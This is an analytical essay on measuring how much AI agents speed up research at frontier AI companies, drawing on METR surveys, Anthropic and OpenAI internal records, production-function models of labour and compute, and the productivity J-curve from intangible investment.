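Surveys are cheap and reach people who would never join a trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked about value as well as speed, because the two can differ a lot. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard. To measure value, METR asked respondents, among other questions, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to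 hire to replace them.

The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to 2-fold gain in value, depending on the question. In one version of the question, the median reported gain in value was 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and respondents expected a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027.

There are good reasons to think these answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap in the 2025 trial, gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. The answer for March 2025 is also doubtful because METR's trial was measuring a slowdown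 at that time, although in different people doing different work.

The 2025 trial suggests a crude correction to the survey's estimate. Developers in the trial thought they were 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's threefold speed gain by 1.5 leaves a twofold gain. Nobody knows whether the bias is still that size. People have had more practice with agents since then, but it's getting harder to remember how long things took without them.

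The best-known self-reported estimate is the median fourfold increase in output from Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll, published in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. The question was worded fairly carefully, asking staff to compare their output with Mythos Preview to their output with no AI at all, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude extra work such as unnecessary dashboards. But Anthropic suspects that many respondents didn't think hard about the definition, and they were rating their own company's product. The same crude correction would reduce the fourfold figure to about 2.7-fold.

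Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is sceptical of the poll. Its full title says that such a gain would lead the author to "radically shorten" their timelines, meaning they would expect very powerful AI much sooner. It also disputes Anthropic's claim that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the observed uplift, and guesses that about fivefold uplift would be enough.

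A very large self-reported uplift can only be accurate if AI speeds up nearly all of a person's work. If AI doesn't help with a quarter of someone's work, their uplift cannot exceed four, even if everything else becomes instant. An uplift of twelve, the average in Anthropic's October polls, would require AI to speed up at least eleven-twelfths of the work. That may be true for some engineers, but probably not for a scientist who spends several hours a week in meetings and reading results.

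### What company records count

Records don't depend on anyone's memory, but they mostly count activity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2021–2024. This is an average over everyone who had contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few very heavy users of agents could account for much of the increase. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

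The number of lines of code can rise without much benefit to research. Staff may give agents clean-up jobs they used to skip, and agents may write more lines than a person would to do the same thing. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in which AI use raised lines of code more than tenfold but had a much smaller effect on the number of software releases. Redwood Research guesses that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would have little value.

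Epoch AI estimates how many hours a person would have needed to make each of 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is more informative than measuring the amount of code because it corrects for long-winded code, but it still counts changes that nobody needed.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI leads, which its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes as one of three measures for the public to follow. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy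 rated AI's role on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. AI leads a task at level 4, where it does most of the work from a high-level request and people only supervise. No work reached level 5.

The underlying change may have been more gradual than the jump from 1% to 26% suggests. A category adds nothing to the total at level 3 and counts in full at level 4, so a modest improvement across many categories can raise the figure sharply. The figure also depends on which tasks are included. Suppose agents lead 10 out of 100 hours' worth of work, and the company then gives them another 20 hours' worth of clean-up that it used to leave undone. The share that AI leads rises from 10% to 25% (30 out of 120), although nobody does any of the original work differently.

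OpenAI's main measure is how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these shares of tasks completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI estimated the hours, since nobody did the same tasks by hand. The results also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose they delegated only checks on training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference code, where agents succeed 25% of the time. If checks rose from 20% to 40% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents didn't improve.

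Researchers also hand over harder work as they come to trust agents, which can hold the success rate down while the agents improve. OpenAI says its researchers are delegating more long and high-level tasks. It also found a notable increase in monitoring of training runs between January and August, which could push the success rate up, so the two effects may partly cancel out. A change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because the success rate at least doubled in both time bands.

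OpenAI researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its drop-in sessions. This evidence is among the more convincing, and it comes from a record that OpenAI didn't set up to measure AI. Agents seem to have replaced some help from colleagues, but this doesn't show how large the overall gain is.

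### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what uplift the eightfold rise in code implies. He treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β).

The exponent β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI. Kwa assumes that AI speeds up only coding, so the amount of other work stays the same and output rises by a factor of 8^β. If β is 0.5, uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

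The estimated uplift depends heavily on β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If coding took only a third of researchers' time, the formula would give an uplift of exactly 2, and if it took a quarter, 1.7. A share above a third seems likely for research engineers but is less certain for research scientists.

The formula also fixes the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. Kwa tried other values while keeping the eightfold rise in code and a β of 0.5.

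| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07 |

When the elasticity is low, extra code helps little without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding and more time on other work. They can only produce eight times as much code in that time if AI has made each hour of coding far more productive. When the elasticity is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the same amount of code. The uplift is almost the same in either case.

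This is partly luck. Kwa shows that the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If output had risen thirtyfold, the same equations would give an uplift of 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at an elasticity of 2. Anthropic's code output is still growing, so this method will become less informative.

AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with code that could ruin an expensive experiment. Kwa therefore also considers a version in which, for example, a 27-fold speed-up on low-stakes code comes with only a threefold speed-up on high-stakes code. This lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7.

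The main objection is that eight times as many lines may contain far less than eight times as much useful code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for the central estimate of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa replies that output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, and that AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch from human to AI coding style cannot explain much of the later growth.

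Kwa's method also infers the value of code from the time researchers choose to spend on it. The inference fails if people write more code because working with agents is fun. Anthropic writes a lot of code for products, such as its coding tool Claude Code, and that code may bring in customers without advancing research.

Nate Rush, one of the researchers behind the 2025 trial, agrees that an uplift above two is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it might have very little value. The real increase would then be closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 in Kwa's formula.

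If AI also made work other than coding 1.3 times as productive, Kwa's original estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2. His central estimate of about 2.5 is reasonable, but Rush's objections are strong enough that the code data alone cannot rule out an uplift below two.

### Agents working alone

Agents could also do research by themselves, but direct tests give mixed results. They do best when people have already set the goal and the scoring. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, while Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

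Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher was about to go down a wrong path, and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

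In Anthropic's more open-ended April 2026 experiment on weak supervisors, Claude agents did far better than two human researchers. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. In everyday work at OpenAI in October 2026, agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

An agent that usually fails alone can still save its user a lot of time, so a success rate that low is compatible with an uplift of two or more. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a researcher four hours, and an agent succeeds at each step 80% of the time. It will complete all ten without help only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). If the researcher spends half an hour per step briefing the agent and checking its work, and redoes the failed steps by hand, each step takes 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.3 hours on average. The project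 then takes 13 hours instead of 40, an uplift of about three.

Researchers at OpenAI often work this way. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July 2026 involved at least one human intervention.

The gain depends heavily on how quickly a person can spot a failure. If briefing and checking took 3.5 hours per step instead of half an hour, the average step would take 4.3 hours and the researcher would be slower with the agent than without it.

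## How much faster does AI progress get when researchers speed up?

If every researcher at an AI company worked ten times as fast, progress would speed up by much less than a factor of ten, because the company would still have the same chips to test ideas on and its training runs would be no bigger. Estimates differ widely. To double the pace of AI progress, a company might need anywhere from five to forty times as much research labour.

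### More labour, same chips

Researchers with more time can make up for some missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, suggest that they could design experiments more carefully and choose better ones to run. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test each idea, and that this takes a lot of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can replace the other. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, the standard formula is

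research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of labour × compute.

Suppose labour and compute both start at 1, and labour rises to 10 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 1, output rises to √10, or about 3.2. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output rises to only 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or about 1.8. Adding labour doesn't shrink the compute term, 0.5/1, so output can't exceed 2 unless compute also grows.

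| Labour | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

Companies keep buying chips, of course. "Fixed" compute here means compute that grows no faster than it would have without the extra labour.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a ρ of −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83), at which unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about thirtyfold. Economists would call labour and compute complements at either value of σ, but only the higher value, with a ceiling of thirty rather than two, leaves room for an enormous acceleration.

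Agents also need chips, and Cunningham and colleagues list a shortage of inference compute as a separate possible bottleneck. If a company gets its tenfold increase in labour by moving a fifth of its experiment chips to agents, output rises 2.8-fold instead of 3.2-fold when σ is 1, and only 1.5-fold when σ is 0.5.

### Work that AI cannot do yet

A tenfold gain in labour is hard while people still have to do some of the work. Suppose AI does 80% of research work 100 times as fast but can't help with the other 20%, such as deciding which problems matter. If every project still needs the same mix of work, each takes 20.8% of the old time (0.8/100 + 0.2 = 0.208), so labour rises 4.8-fold. With compute fixed, research output rises 2.2-fold if σ is 1 and 1.7-fold if σ is 0.5.

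Making the AI another ten times faster would raise the labour gain only from 4.8 to 5.0, while teaching it to do half of the remaining human work would raise the gain to 9.2. Tadepalli's model includes both kinds of improvement, since better technology in the model gets more AI research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

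Research probably doesn't require a fixed mix of coding and other work. Kwa (2026) reasons that if coding had taken half of researchers' time at Anthropic before AI, and code had been useless without a matching amount of other work, staff would have had no reason to write more than twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much. Assuming that people spend their time sensibly, Kwa concludes that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work is at least 0.5. This estimate doesn't cover how well labour can replace chips.

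### What AI companies have bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, from companies' past choices. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A company that minimises its costs responds by using more compute per employee, so they could estimate σ from the size of that response. If the relative price of compute halves, a doubling of compute per employee implies a σ of 1, and a sixfold rise implies a σ of about 2.6.

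This method gave an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that labour can replace compute quite easily. But researchers may have to test ideas at close to the scale of the best current models, and that scale keeps growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, in which companies buy near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

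The answers are opposite because compute got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. At a hypothetical company, wages and headcount stay the same while the price of compute falls to a tenth and frontier training runs come to use 100 times as much compute. A frontier experiment now costs ten times as much. The company buys 100 times as much research compute as before, which is enough for the same number of frontier experiments.

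| Unit of purchase | Price relative to wages | Quantity per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | falls to a tenth | rises 100-fold | 2 |
| Frontier experiments | rises tenfold | unchanged | 0 |

When compute is measured in raw terms, the company appears to readily buy more of whatever gets cheaper, but when it is measured in frontier experiments, the company appears unable to cut back on them even though they have become ten times as expensive.

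The data are too weak to choose between these accounts. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor throughout, the estimates don't change. But a fixed ratio means the number of frontier experiments in the data never changes, so the data cannot show whether companies cut back as experiments got more expensive. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Their headcounts also include operations and product staff, and they guessed many of the wages from sources such as job postings.

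The estimate for raw compute is fragile too. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices, which makes labour and compute mild complements. Whitfill and Wu point out that controlling for the size of training runs should not have changed the result if raw compute were the right measure, but it changed the result completely. That is some reason to prefer the frontier version, but not a strong one, because the frontier version's key input is an assumption.

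### An experiment that could decide it

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. They also want to test how well methods that work in small training runs carry over to large ones, since compute is less of a bottleneck if small runs are a reliable guide. Whitfill and Wu were also planning randomised trials.

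A trial would be most informative if it varied labour and compute together. Suppose some teams get enough AI help to quadruple their labour, and half of all teams get four times the usual compute. With equal weights, the extra labour would multiply output as follows.

| σ | Gain with the usual compute | Gain with four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

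If AI help is more useful to teams with plenty of chips than to teams with few, a shortage of compute is limiting the teams with few. The opposite result would mean that labour is substituting for compute.

Such a trial would be hard to run well because teams copy each other's good ideas, and discoveries are difficult to score. Ho and Whitfill also concede that checking whether an innovation works at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford. But those companies already have to decide which teams get chips, so they could randomise some of the close decisions and lose little.

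### Faster researchers or more of them

Ten times the labour can mean ten times as many researchers, or the same researchers working ten times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research calls these parallel and serial labour acceleration, and considers serial acceleration much more valuable.

Making researchers faster speeds up progress more than adding researchers does, mainly because research steps depend on each other. Suppose a project has ten rounds, and in each one a researcher spends a week interpreting the last result and preparing the next experiment. Someone who works ten times as fast can finish all ten rounds in a week, plus the time spent waiting for experiments. Ten researchers at normal speed can't start round seven until they have seen the result of round six. Most of them will have to work on other projects, which may be less promising or duplicate each other, and they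 will all spend time keeping each other informed.

If these losses make a tenfold increase in researchers equivalent to only a 3.2-fold speed-up, then with equal weights and a σ of 1, the extra researchers raise research output 1.8-fold, while a true tenfold speed-up raises it 3.2-fold.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring, no matter how many people it added. But experiments would not speed up, so a one-day training run would feel to those researchers like ten days.

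AI agents provide both kinds of labour. An agent that writes the code for an experiment in five minutes makes its user faster. Twenty agents that try twenty variations overnight are more like extra staff. The 5.7 workdays of agent time per researcher at OpenAI in October 2026 therefore doesn't imply a 5.7-fold uplift, even if the agents worked as well as people.

### Working backwards from doubled progress

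METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, so one can also start from the rate of progress and estimate how much labour produced it. Cotra does this for a doubling in the rate of capabilities progress.

If growth in training compute doesn't speed up, algorithmic efficiency has to improve more than twice as fast to double the growth in capabilities. If efficiency normally provides a share s of that growth, its pace has to rise by a factor of 1 + 1/s, which is 2.5 when s is two-thirds and 3 when s is one half. Cotra likewise gets about 2.5 to 3, then widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

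To get from algorithmic efficiency to labour, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally and that σ is 1. Research output then grows with the square root of labour, so 2 to 3 times the output takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

This step would fail if σ were 0.5, because output could then never more than double, and AI labour alone could not produce a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, σ must be above 0.5 or compute must have a smaller weight. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which also suggests that σ is not very low. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

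Finally, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Since human staff can't grow much faster than before, uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that Anthropic now needs about tenfold uplift, though substantially more or less is plausible.

Tenfold may be too low, because in the standard model of research, steady progress at 2.5 times the old pace requires research effort to grow 2.5 times as fast. If effort used to triple every year, it now has to grow almost sixteenfold each year. Ordinary growth provides a factor of three, so AI has to provide the remaining factor of about five. With equal weights and no extra experiment compute, that means 27 times as much labour each year. The next table adds this to the initial speed-up of 2.5² = 6.25, ignoring duplicated work.

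| Time at the faster pace | Uplift needed if effort used to double each year | Uplift needed if effort used to triple each year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 6 |
| 3 months | 11 | 14 |
| 6 months | 18 | 32 |
| 12 months | 50 | 169 |

Cotra's figure fits an acceleration that AI has been driving for about three months. METR thinks AI mattered less in late 2025, so the relevant period is probably shorter than a year. But with an uplift near ten, AI labour alone could not have sustained a doubled pace for long unless research has become easier.

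Experiment compute could have provided the rest. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute both rise by the same factor, research output does too, so the initial 2.5-fold speed-up requires only 2.5 times as much of each. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would then fall from METR's 80% to below 50%.

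This is plausible, but a lab with an incentive to buy more chips may not be able to get them, especially when they are scarce. Anthropic's records of experiment compute would show whether it got more.

### Five, eight or forty

Greenblatt's own conversion is similar to Cotra's but gives labour slightly more weight:

research output = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

It also assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs. If researchers work four times faster (a fourfold serial labour acceleration), research output rises to about 2.15 times its old level, and overall progress to about 1.75 times its old pace. Doubling the pace of overall progress takes about a 5.3-fold acceleration. The formula applies at the moment researchers speed up, before they use up the easier ideas.

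Greenblatt says the model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, implies that researchers must speed up about eightfold to double the pace of AI progress. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain, so the estimate, taken literally, means a fortyfold speedup. Greenblatt's formula implies that a fortyfold speedup would make progress more than five times as fast.

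Most of this disagreement could come from the weight on labour. The following figures keep Greenblatt's other assumptions and change only the weights.

| Weight on labour | Weight on experiment compute | Labour needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 3.7-fold |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.3-fold |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 21-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 39-fold |

Greenblatt considers labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 both somewhat plausible. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending at frontier companies. If spending shares are a good guide to weights, a compute share of 75% gives almost exactly Anthropic's fortyfold figure. This makes the claim less strange, although Anthropic hasn't published its reasoning. Greenblatt suggests that the company may have been guessing how high the results of its rough staff survey would have to be, rather than making a claim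 about true serial acceleration.

Kwa's figure of about 3.5 is lower because it applies to doubling the pace of algorithmic research alone. It uses Greenblatt's weights but leaves out training compute's contribution to overall progress. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so 5.3 is the figure to compare with it.

### Do the individual and overall figures fit?

Greenblatt's formula also gives the uplift that METR's results would require. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it made progress about 1.6 times as fast by METR's main estimate and about 1.3 times as fast by the lower one, which uses data on all developers.

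| AI's effect on overall progress | Uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 2.0-fold |
| 1.6 times as fast | 3.2-fold |
| 2 times as fast | 5.3-fold |

Evidence on individual researchers suggested an uplift of around 2 by mid-2026, and Kwa's central estimate from code output was 2.5. These figures fit the lower METR estimate well but are below what the main estimate requires, and the gap widens once ideas get harder to find.

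Timing explains some of the gap, because agents were improving and spreading quickly. METR's pilot found a 1.8-fold speed-up between two Claude models only a few months apart. An uplift of two in the spring could easily have become three or more by October. But METR's figure of 1.9 describes progress over the whole year to October 2026, and uplift was lower for most of that year. New methods also take time to reach a finished model, so the latest gains in uplift can't have contributed much to that progress.

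METR's result was surprisingly high compared with Greenblatt's expectations. In April, Greenblatt guessed that serial acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55-fold, which under the formula makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Either uplift grew much faster than Greenblatt expected, or something else contributed to the result.

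Cotra notes that the required tenfold uplift is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff reported informally in October. This is weak support because the required uplift could be sixfold or thirtyfold under reasonable assumptions, and people have overestimated their own speed-up before.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible if AI has made progress perhaps 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast and the rest of the acceleration came from more experiment compute or better training methods. They are much harder to reconcile if AI alone has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress. With an uplift of 2.5, a doubling would be possible only if research progress depended on labour alone and not on experiment compute.

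## What does unmeasured investment hide?

A researcher who spends a month building a better tool for running experiments discovers nothing that month, but the tool may save the whole team time for years. Someone who counts only discoveries will see wasted effort in that month and unexplained progress afterwards. AI companies do a lot of this building, so growth accounting can make their research look slower or faster than it is.

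### How the J-curve works

Economists call spending on software, data, training and reorganisation intangible investment. It pays off later, but accounts often don't count it as capital. A firm that installs computers also has to retrain its staff and redesign how work moves between departments, which can cost far more than the machines. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) works out how leaving out this investment affects productivity statistics.

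While the firm is reorganising, it has the same workers and machines but makes fewer products. Measured productivity falls because statisticians don't count the new way of working as output. Once the reorganisation is finished, output rises, and statisticians credit the rise to TFP because they never recorded the new way of working as an asset. Measured growth is too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error looks roughly like a J. The dip is most likely with a general-purpose technology such as electricity, which needs a lot of reorganisation before it raises output.

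Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a correction:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (growth of hidden investment − growth of capital).

Here η is hidden investment as a share of true output, which includes that investment. The formula subtracts capital growth because the standard method credits ordinary capital with all income that doesn't go to labour, including income from hidden assets. The formula assumes that the stock of hidden assets grows as fast as ordinary capital. Suppose η is 5%, measured TFP grows 1% a year and capital grows 3% a year.

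| Growth of hidden investment | True TFP growth |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.80% |
| 3% | 0.95% |
| −7% | 0.45% |

The error in measured productivity growth is large only when unmeasured investment grows much faster or slower than capital. If an economy invests heavily in intangibles at a steady pace, its measured productivity growth is nearly right.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock prices to estimate the size of the hidden assets. Investors valued each dollar of a company's R&D capital at roughly two dollars, which suggests that a dollar of hidden assets came with it. The researchers had no comparable company data for computers and software, so they assumed a ratio of ten to one, based on an earlier study that found about twelve to one.

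| Investment | Correction to the level of US TFP by 2016–2017 |
|---|---|
| R&D | −1.6% |
| Computer hardware | +3.2% |
| Software | +12.4% |

With all three corrections, US TFP was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. The R&D correction is small because R&D spending had grown steadily for decades. Software spending kept growing faster than other investment, so its hidden assets were still building up. The software correction depends heavily on the assumed ratio of ten and is smaller at lower ratios.

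Unmeasured investment does not explain the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004. Official TFP growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. Corrected for unmeasured investment, it fell slightly more, from 2.20% to 0.71%.

### The same curve inside an AI company

An AI company has several kinds of hidden asset. Its staff build tools for briefing agents and checking the agents' work. They write training environments, which are sets of automatically scored practice tasks for reinforcement learning. They also collect data and train models that the company never releases but uses to teach later models or to do research. The staff time and compute count as research effort immediately, but the benefits appear in a capability index only when a later model scores higher.

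*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats all model development as investment in "model capital". It estimates that US spending on AI compute was $219 billion in 2025, and assumes that about half of the compute went to research and training. That half would be about $110 billion, but the estimate doesn't separate work on the next model from work on tools for later ones.

In this invented example, a company has 100 units of research effort (people and chips combined) in every period. Each unit of effort produces either one improvement in algorithmic efficiency or one unit of tools. Each unit of tools then does the work of half a unit of effort in every later period.

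| Period | Counted effort | Work done by tools | Work spent building tools | Improvements | Apparent productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 100 | 15 | 30 | 85 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 130 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

Apparent productivity is improvements divided by counted effort. True productivity is everything the company produces, including tools, divided by all the work that goes in. True productivity never changes, but apparent productivity falls 30% in period 2 and rises 53% between periods 3 and 4.

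Improvements rise by 45 in that last jump. Moving people and chips from building tools back to ordinary research accounts for 30 of these, and the additional tools account for only 15. A company in a hurry to release a model could get most of this jump at any time by cancelling its longer-term projects.

The company still makes 30% more improvements in period 4 than in period 1, and if the tools are AI agents, AI is speeding up its research in that period. But it would be wrong to conclude that the pace will keep rising. After four periods the company has made 385 improvements, fewer than the 400 it would have made without any tools. Its total will be higher than it would have been without tools by the end of period 5 if the tools still work. They may not, because a training environment is of little use once models can solve everything in it.

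The measured speedup also depends on the reference period. Progress in period 4 is 1.3 times as fast as in period 1 but 1.7 times as fast as the average of periods 2 and 3. METR's estimate for Anthropic compares recent progress with a period that included a stretch of relatively weak progress before late 2025. Heavy investment in training environments would produce such a stretch, although there is no public evidence that this happened.

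Several accounting errors could therefore hide a real speed-up or create a false one.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Counting the effort that goes into tools but not the tools, while tool-building is growing | Hides a real speed-up |
| Judging progress by released models while better ones stay inside the company | Hides a real speed-up |
| Leaving out the work of finished tools, data and environments | Creates a false rise in research productivity |
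| Mistaking a cut in tool-building for better research | Creates a false speed-up |
| Leaving out data and environments bought from suppliers | Creates a false rise in research productivity |
| Using a period of heavy tool-building as the reference | Exaggerates a speed-up |

METR avoided the error about released models by using scores for unreleased ones. The other errors are harder to rule out from outside the companies. Agent use has grown so quickly in 2026 that companies are probably putting a rising share of their effort into tools for agents, which would make current research look less productive than it is. But environments built in 2025 may be contributing to results now, which would have the opposite effect. Chan and colleagues want companies to keep records of researchers' time, which would help if the records separated work on the next model from work on tools.

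Stock prices are unlikely to settle the question for AI companies. There are few frontier companies to compare, and their valuations depend heavily on hopes for future sales, which may have little to do with the cost of their tools.

### How official statistics record AI research

National statistics already count some intangibles as investment. The BEA has counted software this way in the US accounts since 1999, and the international rules added R&D in 2008. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) explains with simple examples how the accounts treat AI.

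If a telephone company pays $100 for a customer-service program that uses AI, statisticians record $100 of investment in software. If the company develops the program itself, spending $50 on research and $50 on programming, they record $50 of investment in R&D and $50 in software, even though nobody sold anything. If a software firm pays $25 for a three-month licence to an AI coding tool, then sells a program it wrote with the tool for $100, statisticians count the licence as an input the firm used up, so the two companies together add $100 to GDP. Any time the tool saved should raise the software firm's profits, but statisticians cannot use the accounts to separate that gain from its other profits.

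Experiments and training at an AI company should mostly count as investment in R&D. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis bases its R&D figures mainly on surveys of what companies spend. If a company made twice as many discoveries on the same budget, its recorded investment would stay the same. A price index could correct this by showing that discoveries had become cheaper, but companies seldom sell individual discoveries, so there are few prices to collect.

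Data gets even less attention. Current national accounts don't treat it as a separate asset. New international rules will change that, but not soon. A British survey of about 400 firms implied that investment in data was around 10% of market-sector output, compared with about 4% for software.

### Quality and free use

Statisticians also need prices to convert spending into real output. If a better product sells at the old price, they should record a price cut. For AI, it is very unclear how large that cut should be.

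Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance. At a fixed level, the price per token falls 97% a year, or 35-fold. Answers also become about 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of a useful answer falls only about 16-fold. Spending on AI compute grew about 2.4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, so real output of AI answers grew about 39-fold a year (2.4 × 16).

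Official statisticians make much more cautious quality adjustments, and 20% to 30% a year is unusually large for them. If prices fell by 30%, the same spending would imply only about 3.5-fold growth in real output. The 39-fold figure is probably too high as a measure of economic value, because someone who uses a model to summarise emails gains little when it gets better at mathematics. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that benchmark gains may not translate into economic value.

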